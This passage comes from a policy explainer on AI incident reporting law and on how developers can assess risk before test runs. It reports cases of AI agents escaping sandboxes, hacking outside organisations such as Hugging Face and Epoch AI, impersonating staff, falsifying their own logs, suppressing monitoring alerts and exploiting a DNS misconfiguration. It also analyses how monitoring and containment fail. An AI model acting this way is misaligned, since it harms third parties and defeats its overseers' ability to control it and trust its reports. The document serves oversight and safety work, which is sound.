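California may move in the same direction. In September Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Their report, published on November 16, recommends wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to adopt these changes. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with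 legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law.

The best argument for requiring reports of near misses and test incidents is OpenAI's experience. Its agents had been escaping from tests for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and no one outside the company learned of this through a mandatory report. A harm threshold also makes the duty to report depend on whether an incident happens to cause harm, as that breach showed.

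Opponents worry about the volume of reports. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and training rewards the successful ones, so a model may attempt something forbidden thousands of times while a filter blocks every attempt. If each attempt counted as a near miss, the few important reports would be hard to find. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous duties can lead to too many reports, or discourage people from taking part at all. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers' staff already struggle to check the alerts from their monitoring systems.

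Figures from 2026 suggest that a carefully drafted rule would not produce an unmanageable number of reports. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases of unauthorized access to another organization's systems, or about one in 120 million. NASA receives more than 10,000 aviation reports a month, so a small office could read 80. But the AI figures cover only events that the companies found and exclude attempts that safeguards stopped. A rule that also covered those attempts could produce thousands of reports a day.

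One solution would be to require an individual report only when an agent gets past at least one safeguard, and a count of all other attempts. Suppose an agent in training requests a blocked website 5,000 times and the filter stops every request. The developer could report the number of attempts and training runs in one line of the quarterly summary of internal-use risks that it must already send to the state. If the agent got around the filter and failed only because the website was down, the developer would file an individual report.

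Because a developer knows how many times it ran its own tests, a count of this kind would also come with a denominator, which most incident data lack. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that for most uses of AI, such as deepfakes, nobody knows how many times harm could have occurred.

Requiring developers to report test failures could also make them test less aggressively. California's law partly addresses this by excluding deception that an evaluation is designed to elicit, and any wider duty would need a similar exclusion. The boundary is hard to draw. For example, OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking but not an escape. A workable rule might exclude behavior that a test was designed to elicit, but only while that behavior stayed inside the test environment.

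The belief that near misses warn of later accidents is still based mainly on evidence from aviation, nuclear power and medicine. The Hugging Face breach is a good example from AI, but one example is not enough to establish how often AI near misses lead to something worse.

### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose combining three reporting channels. Organizations would have to report certain serious incidents, and they and their staff could voluntarily report others. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own channel, which Dixon and Frase call citizen reporting. A single authority would set minimum requirements for all three channels, and agencies and private bodies could adapt those requirements to their fields.

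The case for relying on voluntary reports is that they can be unusually frank. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes two from November. An evaluation company, Trajectory Labs, had given AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, they recognized the copy and twice found their way back to the original. No law required either organization to publish anything, but Trajectory Labs described its own failures, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave.

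Neely thinks each organization was open partly because it knew the other would publish. The example therefore applies less well when those affected, like the Philadelphia police, notice nothing until the company tells them. Neely also concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect.

A purely mandatory system would be simpler to enforce, but companies might report only the minimum. Gailmard and colleagues want an "incentive compatible" system, in which reporting honestly is in a company's own interest. They therefore pair a narrow duty to report with voluntary reports, which would cost companies less and build trust. Dixon and Frase put more weight on coverage and would gather incidents across all sectors and applications.

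There is reasonable evidence that several reporting channels yield more information than one does. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in which at least 10 other systems added to the reports from the main system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. Information about AI incidents is probably at least as scattered, because one company may train a model, another may build the app and a third may run it.

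The drawback is that someone has to combine the reports. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors had matched 2,813 reports to 547 incidents, or about five per incident. From January 2027, a developer may send the same incident to California, New York and Illinois. The three states ask for the same four items, so their data should be easy to compare, which answers one of Dixon and Frase's objections to leaving reporting to the states. But the states would need a shared reference number for each incident to avoid counting it three times.

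### Should the law protect candid reports?

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, the same information would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove a case against the company. The law can reduce this risk in several ways that protect very different things.

| Protection | What it does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
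| Public-records exemption | Lets an agency refuse requests for the report from journalists, competitors and others | Lawsuits and prosecutions, in which a court may order the company to hand it over |
| Legal privilege | Keeps confidential communications between a company and its lawyers out of court | Using the underlying facts and ordinary business records |
| Limit on use as evidence | Stops courts or regulators from using the report against the company | Using the same facts if they come from another source |
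| Safe harbor | Reduces or removes a penalty if the company reports promptly and in good faith | Penalties and claims outside the safe harbor's terms |

The three state AI laws provide only the public-records exemption. Companies can seek more protection by having outside lawyers direct an investigation so that its findings are privileged. This may help in court, but it can leave engineers with fewer written lessons. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies worried about litigation sometimes deliberately keep less documentation, which leaves little information for a later report.

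Supporters of stronger protection point to aviation, where limited immunity encourages pilots to report their own mistakes. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. Kara recommends piloting safe harbors for AI developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes combining safe harbors with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

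The objection to a safe harbor for developers who report incidents is that it would also protect negligent developers. For example, a developer might ignore three warnings about an open internet connection in its test environment, and an agent might then escape and delete a clinic's appointment records. If the developer reported this within a day, a broad safe harbor might leave the clinic to pay for damage caused by the developer's carelessness.

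A narrower protection would bar the clinic from using the report in court but still let it sue over the conduct, relying on its own server records and any logs the court ordered the developer to produce. Moran's bill in Congress follows this approach. This approach works only if the clinic knows whom to sue, and victims of AI agents often don't. A law that keeps reports both confidential and out of court should therefore also require the developer to tell the victims. It should exclude reckless or deliberate misconduct from the protection, much as the aviation program excludes crimes.

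Both sides can cite California's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta uses the company's own publications against it, including its disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and a research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson cited its detailed reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Other developers could conclude that publishing less is safer for them.

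But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit, while telling investigators about more than 80. The attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may have disclosed the fuller count because of legal pressure. No court has ruled on the allegations.

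The case also shows that a safe harbor from fines alone might not change much. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change its testing or give up profits could cost far more. A California safe harbor also wouldn't bind other states, so only Congress could offer nationwide protection. Pennsylvania's attorney general, for example, has joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

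The evidence for protection comes mostly from pilots and physicians, who decide as individuals whether to admit a mistake. A company with a legal duty to report has to file something. Protection is therefore most useful for near misses, which companies could otherwise ignore, and for detailed explanations that a short mandatory form does not require. It is harder to justify for the basic facts of a serious incident.

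### Who should receive reports and investigate?

People tend to be more open with a body that cannot punish them, which is why NASA rather than the aviation regulator runs the reporting system for pilots. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want many reports if they suggest its oversight has failed. But a body without enforcement powers can only warn companies and hope they act, and it could not promise AI developers the anonymity that pilots get.

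American governments have not settled on where AI developers should report incidents. California's reports go to an emergency agency and New York's go to an office inside a financial regulator, while the two most detailed bills in Congress would use the Commerce Department. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches and other incidents to the federal government.

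A single point of contact could serve several agencies. The Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, accepts reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency. An AI equivalent could send reports of stolen models to law enforcement and reports of hospital injuries to the FDA. This would suit urgent mandatory reports. Developers would probably not volunteer reports of near misses to an office that forwarded them to prosecutors, so near misses would still need a separate channel.

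Someone must also decide which incident reports need attention first. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), counts this triage among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then verifies what they say. It adds that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's short reporting form and lack of investigative powers make that harder.

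Kara recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Dixon and Frase propose a permanent agency to find root causes and recommend safety measures, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. The NTSB lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim think these participants are more willing to cooperate because of the information they gain.

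METR and Redwood Research found the falsified logs when they reviewed the Hugging Face breach, which is some direct evidence in favor of outside investigation. Their review did not cover the warnings from May or how staff responded to them, which an investigator with legal powers could also have examined.

California has begun to regulate the auditors who might do such work. Newsom signed one law that sets a framework for independent AI audits and another that creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The November recommendations, which the legislature has not adopted, would go further by licensing auditors and requiring them to give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. They would also have the Office of Emergency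 Services investigate after every emergency order to shut down a model. That rule alone would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which ended before OpenAI knew about it.

Independence will be hard to achieve in such a small field. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, which decide whether to work with them again. The November report suggests that state officials could assign auditors instead. People also move between organizations in the field. Among contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. This doesn't imply misconduct, but an investigation agency would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

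Investigators also need evidence. Kara recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, so that they cannot avoid awkward findings by keeping few records. Sidhu and colleagues note that detailed logs raise privacy concerns, so such a rule would have to limit how long companies keep users' conversations. Kara also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent carried out an action. Hugging Face announced an intrusion without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. An agent could carry a digital identifier, but an escaped agent might remove it, so network records would still matter.

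Records that a model can alter are less trustworthy. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize this. The falsified logs at OpenAI illustrate this concern. Investigators should therefore compare a model's account with records it could not change.

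Under Kara's remaining recommendation, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure after an investigation, an authority would check that they did, and other developers would learn the lessons. A company could choose its own remedy, as nuclear operators do, provided that it explained the remedy and carried it out. That would address the objection a company might raise that officials should not dictate engineering decisions. Data about the hazard had been available for years before the collision near Reagan National Airport, which is a good reason to insist on the follow-up.

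### How much should the public see?

Publication lets researchers, customers and legislators check what companies say about themselves. Without it, the public cannot tell whether the reporting laws work. Wei and Heim also describe how manufacturers in other industries have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a description of a security flaw can help attackers and a description of an unreleased model can help competitors. Wei and Heim distinguish security information, which can be risky to share, from information about safety hazards, which others need to learn from. Many AI incidents involve both. For example, a report on the Hugging Face breach has to cover the flaw that let the agents out and the behavior that led them to use it.

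Timing can resolve part of this conflict. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details once the maker has fixed it. An AI authority could similarly publish a short notice soon after an incident and a fuller account after the repair. OpenAI's technical report suggests that this is possible, because it described in considerable detail how the agents escaped a little over a month after the breach. A trade secret may stay valuable after the repair, but the authority could leave out how a company trained its model and still explain, for example, that staff ignored an alert.

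Developers could also share lessons among themselves without publishing them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that such reports would help developers update their safety policies when a competitor discovers a new danger. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and capabilities of concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), details of how they use this agreement are unclear. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members share under it.

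Publishing incident counts for each company would be the riskiest form of openness, because companies that monitor carefully would find more incidents and look less safe. An authority that publishes counts should also publish how much each company's systems are used and how each company searches for incidents. Accounts of individual cases are usually more informative than counts.

### Users, victims, small developers and open models

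The state laws place the reporting duty on companies that train very large models. In SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Matias and Zhang argue that New York already needs wider coverage. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and that this worm could change its strategy as it spread. They also report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. A small model with access to a company's payment system may be more dangerous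 than a much larger one that only answers questions.

Critics of computing thresholds would instead judge risk by how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it can reach. Supporters of keeping a threshold argue that a developer can calculate computing use in advance, and that regulators would have only a handful of companies to supervise. An agent's tools and surroundings can change every time a customer connects it to something new, so under the critics' test a small business might not know whether the law applied to it.

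A duty based on outcomes would avoid some of this uncertainty. It could require anyone operating an agent that took over another organization's computer to report the incident, whatever the size of the model. A small business would have nothing to file unless that happened, but it would still need to know about the rule and might lack the staff to recognize or investigate an incident.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually cannot see what users do with them, so a duty that starts when the developer learns of an incident would rarely apply. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend across the supply chain to the companies that host, adapt and use these models. Pesticide reporting in the United States, which draws on farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and state agencies, shows that this is feasible but takes a lot of organization.

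Companies that test AI models can fall outside the present rules. Trajectory Labs ran the agents that attacked Epoch AI's website, but running another company's model does not make a business a frontier developer. The model's developer might not learn about such an incident unless the testers or the victim reported it.

Users and victims can already report to California and New York. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented California's channel as one of SB 53's safety benefits. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, and the state need not review what the public sends. A victim is badly placed to judge whether an event qualifies. Hugging Face could describe an intrusion, but it could not have known whether a model had deceived OpenAI's staff. The public form should therefore ask what happened and leave the legal classification to officials.

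If anyone can report, ordinary complaints about chatbots could crowd out serious incidents. Companies could handle most complaints through their own channels, which China already requires AI providers to run, and pass severe cases to the state. This would depend on companies forwarding complaints that make them look bad. People who do not trust them to do so need a direct route to the authorities, and some will want to remain anonymous. Anonymous reports can reveal incidents that nobody would otherwise mention, but investigators may have no way to ask follow-up questions.

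Workers often know more than users or victims. The November recommendations would extend California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Matias and Zhang add that some organizations have reasons to avoid reporting under New York's law. They recommend tools that make reporting cheaper, along with strong standards for disclosing and limiting conflicts of interest.

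## How can a developer assess risks before an incident happens?

Before a training run, test or release, a developer can write down how it might go wrong, which safeguards should prevent that, and how often those safeguards are likely to fail. Someone with the power to refuse then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The federal practices of October 2026 recommend such an assessment before any of these activities, though one assessment can cover many runs, according to National Law Review. The work has seven steps:

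1. List what the model can reach and do.
2. Write scenarios in which this leads to harm.
3. Trace the causes of each scenario and the safeguards against it.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is.
5. Set limits on acceptable risk.
6. Name the people who may approve the run or release.
7. Decide what would force a new assessment.

The examples below follow a hypothetical developer that plans to run an agent 10,000 times to test how well it repairs software. The agent is supposed to stay inside a sandbox with no internet access.

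### What could go wrong

The list of what an agent can access should cover every tool, password, network connection and shared service in the test environment, including those the agent has no reason to use. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through an internal software service. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company now recommends staging attacks on every service a model could access during training, even a store of saved web pages.

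A model's abilities are harder to list, because a test shows only what the testers managed to draw out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as showing the minimum a model can do, since better tools or techniques may bring out more.

Scenarios should be specific enough for an engineer to check. For example, an agent cannot install a library it needs, finds an open connection to the internet, and logs in to another company's server with a leaked password. "The agent misbehaves" is too vague. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that developers must also look beyond a system's intended uses, but that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse it.

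*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, reviews methods from other industries that AI developers can use. In the fishbone method, a group starts with an unwanted event and keeps asking why and how it might occur until the answers stop being useful. For example, a group that asked how an agent could avoid being shut down might discover that nobody watches the test during shift changes. Koessler and Schuett also recommend keeping at least two different classifications of catastrophic risks, because any single one will have gaps, and reviewing them every three or six months.

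### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event at its center, with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. Safeguards meant to prevent the event sit between the causes and the center, and safeguards meant to limit the damage sit between the center and the consequences.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build products with AI agents, includes a script for the exercise. The participant chooses a risk, places it in the center and lists its causes, which need not be technical. For each cause, the interviewer asks what the team has done to stop it from leading to the event, and what made that difficult. They then do much the same for the consequences. A simple version for the invented developer might look like this:

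| Part of the diagram | Entry | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Left: cause | An engineer leaves a network connection open | Automatic check of the network before each run |
| Left: cause | The agent goes beyond its task to get a better score | Training that does not reward this; monitoring that stops the run |
| Center: event | The agent reaches an outside system | |
| Right: consequence | The agent copies another company's data | No working passwords in the sandbox; a limit on outgoing data |
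| Right: consequence | The agent damages a system that people depend on | Automatic shutdown; a contact list for warning the owner |

The team then looks for causes and consequences with weak safeguards or none. It should also check that each safeguard exists and works. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a bow-tie diagram for losing control of a powerful agent that includes coordinated international shutdown protocols as a safeguard. Governments have not agreed on any such protocols, so a developer could not count on them today.

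The bow-tie's main weakness is that it treats each path through the diagram separately. One careless change to the network could both open a route to the internet and cut off the monitoring system, but the diagram would show two separate safeguards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) contrasts the bow-tie with system-theoretic process analysis, which also treats interactions between components as possible causes. A simpler supplement is a causal map, in which a group draws arrows between all the events it has thought of and looks for loops and events that influence many others.

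### Failure mode analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the parts of a system rather than with an accident. Engineers list each component and ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. They fix the failures with the highest products first, then score them again.

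The scores below are invented.

| Component | Failure and effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test instructions | No ban on submitting forms, so the agent sends a false message to a real website | 5 | 5 | 7 | 175 |
| Network filter | A connection stays open, so the agent can reach the internet | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Monitoring | An alert arrives but the run continues | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
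| Log storage | The agent can edit its own log, so investigators cannot trust it | 6 | 2 | 9 | 108 |

This method is good at finding mundane faults that nobody would write a scenario about, but it covers only the components on the list. The false police tip in Philadelphia involved no broken equipment, so an analysis would have predicted it only if someone had listed the instructions as a component that could fail.

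The products can also mislead, because the scores are rankings, not measurements. A failure scored 10 for severity and 2 on the other two scales gets 40 points, while one scored 4 on all three gets 64, although the first might kill someone. Teams should therefore review every very severe failure, whatever its product. The analysis also considers failures one at a time, so it tends to miss accidents that require several at once, as the escape of a test agent usually does.

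### A worked calculation

Suppose that in the invented test, the network is misconfigured in 1 run in 50, the agent acts out of scope in 1 run in 20, and monitoring fails to stop it 1 time in 5. The agent reaches an outside system, which counts as an incident here, only if all three happen. If monitoring stops an out-of-scope agent that had an open connection, that is a near miss.

If the three events are independent, meaning that none makes another more likely, the developer can multiply their probabilities:

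1/50 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/5,000

In 10,000 runs, the developer should expect 2 incidents and 8 near misses. If the agent notices open connections and exploits half of those it meets, the developer should instead expect 20 incidents and 80 near misses.

| In 10,000 runs | Independent events | Agent exploits half of the misconfigurations |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured runs | 200 | 200 |
| Agent acts out of scope in these runs | 10 | 100 |
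| Monitoring stops it (near misses) | 8 | 80 |
| Agent reaches an outside system (incidents) | 2 | 20 |

The developer's three original figures could still be correct. At a rate of 1 in 20, the agent acts out of scope in 500 of the 10,000 runs. In the independent case, 10 of those 500 are misconfigured runs. In the other case, 100 are, and the remaining 400 are spread over the 9,800 runs with a correctly configured network. A developer that measured each rate separately would get the same three numbers in both cases and miss a tenfold difference in risk.

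Assuming that failures are independent is often fair for equipment that wears out at random, but an agent can look for a gap and use it. The federal practices advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in National Law Review. On September 20, 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to get limited access to the internet.

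Monitoring may not be independent either. If an agent that can exploit the gap also evades monitoring half the time, the 10,000 runs produce 50 near misses, down from 80, and 50 incidents, more than double the earlier number. If the same misconfiguration disables monitoring altogether, there are 100 incidents and no near misses, so a developer that judged safety by near misses would think the test was going well.

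A developer can deliberately open a connection to a decoy server, then measure how often the agent uses it and how often monitoring stops the run. Federal agencies recommend testing controls with both humans and AI systems, but using AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

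Such a test should cover everything from the alert to the shutdown, because a developer that counted a quick alert as a success would underestimate the risk. In the September case, OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to shut it down, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

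OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the system would catch the next escape, because OpenAI built the new safeguards after learning how this one happened.

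The calculation gives only the likelihood that the agent gets out. Severity depends on what the agent can do next, so the developer should record severity separately. Twenty visits to a public chatbot are less serious than one shutdown of a hospital's computers, and averaging their severity would misrepresent both.

### Limits, approval and reassessment

If each run has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an incident, 10,000 runs have an 86% chance of causing at least one. A developer that will accept only a 1% chance that the whole test leads to an intrusion into someone else's system would have to reduce the risk per run to about one in a million, which is 200 times lower. Better monitoring alone is unlikely to achieve this, but removing the internet connection might. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access.

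The developer should write down its limits before it sees the estimates, or it may be tempted to choose limits that the test results already meet. Ziosi and colleagues place this decision in the planning stage of risk management, before any analysis. The limits should differ by severity. For example, a developer might tolerate several blocked attempts a week but no realistic path to a death.

Next, the developer names the people who may approve the run. The federal practices call for a run to start or resume only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. OpenAI's September 29 guidelines go further. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the evidence, and each should be able to veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run should also be assessed on its safety in their performance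 reviews. This gives them a reason to care about safety, but reviews that only counted incidents would discourage them from looking for any.

An approval should lapse when the facts behind it change. Reasons for a new assessment include a more capable version of the model, a new tool or password, a change to the network, and an incident at another company with a similar setup. The developer can also compare test results with its own forecast. If it expected 8 near misses in 10,000 runs but has seen 8 in the first 1,000, it should stop the test, because that is the rate it would expect if the agent were exploiting half of the open connections.

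OpenAI did something similar on August 7, when it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework and extended its strictest monitoring rule to all of the model's work with tools. After the Hugging Face breach, it had also paused many research jobs and assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

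### One record for assessment and reporting

A developer can note which reporting rules each scenario might trigger. The table lists these rules for four versions of the invented test, assuming that the state laws cover the developer and that it has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Scenario | State AI laws | EU Code of Practice | Federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops the agent before it gets out | No report, unless the agent's deception materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate report | Control near-miss |
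| The agent copies another company's data and nobody is hurt | Probably no report, with the same exception | 5 days, if the breach is serious | Control incident |
| The agent disables a clinic's system and a patient is seriously injured | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from January 1, 2027 | 15 days; 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Control incident |
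| The agent falsifies its log to hide what it did | Same deadlines, if this materially increased catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to elicit it | Only if a serious breach or a listed harm results | Control incident, if significant |

The record should also note where the law is unclear, such as whether the EU's AI Act covers an unreleased model in a test.

For each scenario, the developer lists the facts that would settle the matter, such as whether anyone was hurt or whether the agent hid its actions, and where the evidence would be. If nobody can name a log that would reveal deception, the developer has found a gap in its monitoring before an incident. The developer can also record who would file the report and to whom. Large developers can use the same record for the summaries of internal-use risk that they must send to the states.

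In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes the legal analysis as part of its response to an incident. A developer that did most of this analysis in advance would save time under a 72-hour deadline. A plaintiff could use a record of this analysis as evidence that the developer foresaw the harm, but the record would also show which precautions the developer took.

### What leading developers do now

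OpenAI's framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company sorts models into three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation. At the top tier for hacking, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI may treat a model as having reached a higher tier if it cannot rule that out. It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. When it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them.

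These tiers describe a model's capabilities, not how often a test will go wrong, and the framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released. It would not have required a calculation like the one above before the July test. OpenAI's newer safety cases come closer to that kind of calculation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

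Under the September guidelines, a safety case for a training run covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. It also includes the remaining risks and a "pre-mortem", in which people who doubt the plan explain how it could fail. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, The Indian Express reports. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. But by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

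In its November post, OpenAI describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. During research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. In the second stage, employees can give the model access to the internet, company messages and code, so its good behavior matters more.

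The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of risks that may be incomplete. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He is right to count blocked attempts when assessing risk, whatever the reporting laws require, because they are the best data a developer has on how its agents behave.

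The broadest independent comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies. Five had published safety frameworks. Anthropic's received the highest grade (B-), followed by OpenAI's (C+), Google DeepMind's (C), Meta's (C-) and xAI's (D). The experts considered Anthropic's the most detailed and credited it with outside reviews of its risk reports and an officer responsible for the framework.

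The panel mainly criticizes companies' limits and approval processes. Companies rarely state their limits as numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's hacking tiers refer to "many" systems, which could mean 5 or 500. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. The index recommends ending that power. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. OpenAI's individual vetoes would be an improvement, at least for training runs.

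The index also found that companies give too little attention to internal use. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That is too late for some of the risks the testing is meant to cover.

The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies reported. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's changes. The panel criticized four companies, including OpenAI, for weakening their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. OpenAI has since paused some of its training twice, both times after an agent had escaped. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that assessing risks in advance can change what a developer does. The model had done worse than its predecessor in tests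 of whether it was honest about its actions and stayed within its task, and OpenAI held it back before any customer used it.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Nobody has enough data to calculate how often a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, and figures from an older model may not apply to its successor. A risk assessment can also make a weak guess look precise, and a manager who wants to start a training run may prefer the lowest estimate.

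Other figures come from counting, but they are imprecise when the sample is small. Suppose the developer got its figure of 1 in 50 by checking 100 runs and finding 2 with an open connection. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. The forecast of 2 incidents in 10,000 runs would therefore range from about 0.2 to 7, even if the other two figures were exact and all three events were independent. Checking another 1,000 runs would narrow the range with little effort.

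When developers have no incidents to count, they can still collect expert opinions carefully. In the Delphi technique, experts answer separately and give their reasons. They then see one another's answers without names and can revise their own. This reduces the influence of the most senior expert, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

Some evidence suggests that scores based on a model's behavior can predict loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes scoring models on several risk factors, multiplying the scores and comparing the results with how often the models got out of control in long simulations. The correlation was 0.57 across models and scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini was more prone to loss of control, so a limit based on ability alone would have missed the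 difference. A correlation of that size can help a developer decide which model to watch more closely, but it can't show how many incidents to expect, and the simulations may differ from real use.

Rough numbers are also enough to compare safeguards. If the invented developer cuts its monitoring's failure rate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20, incidents fall by three quarters, whether it started with 2 incidents or 20. The developer can weigh that reduction against the cost of better monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI estimates its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

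A developer can also check a specific forecast, such as "8 near misses in 10,000 runs", against the results, whereas almost any result is compatible with "the risk is low". If the decision to go ahead depends on whether the true figure is 2 or 20, and the developer cannot tell which, it should strengthen the containment before starting.

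## How should a developer get from a warning sign to a report?

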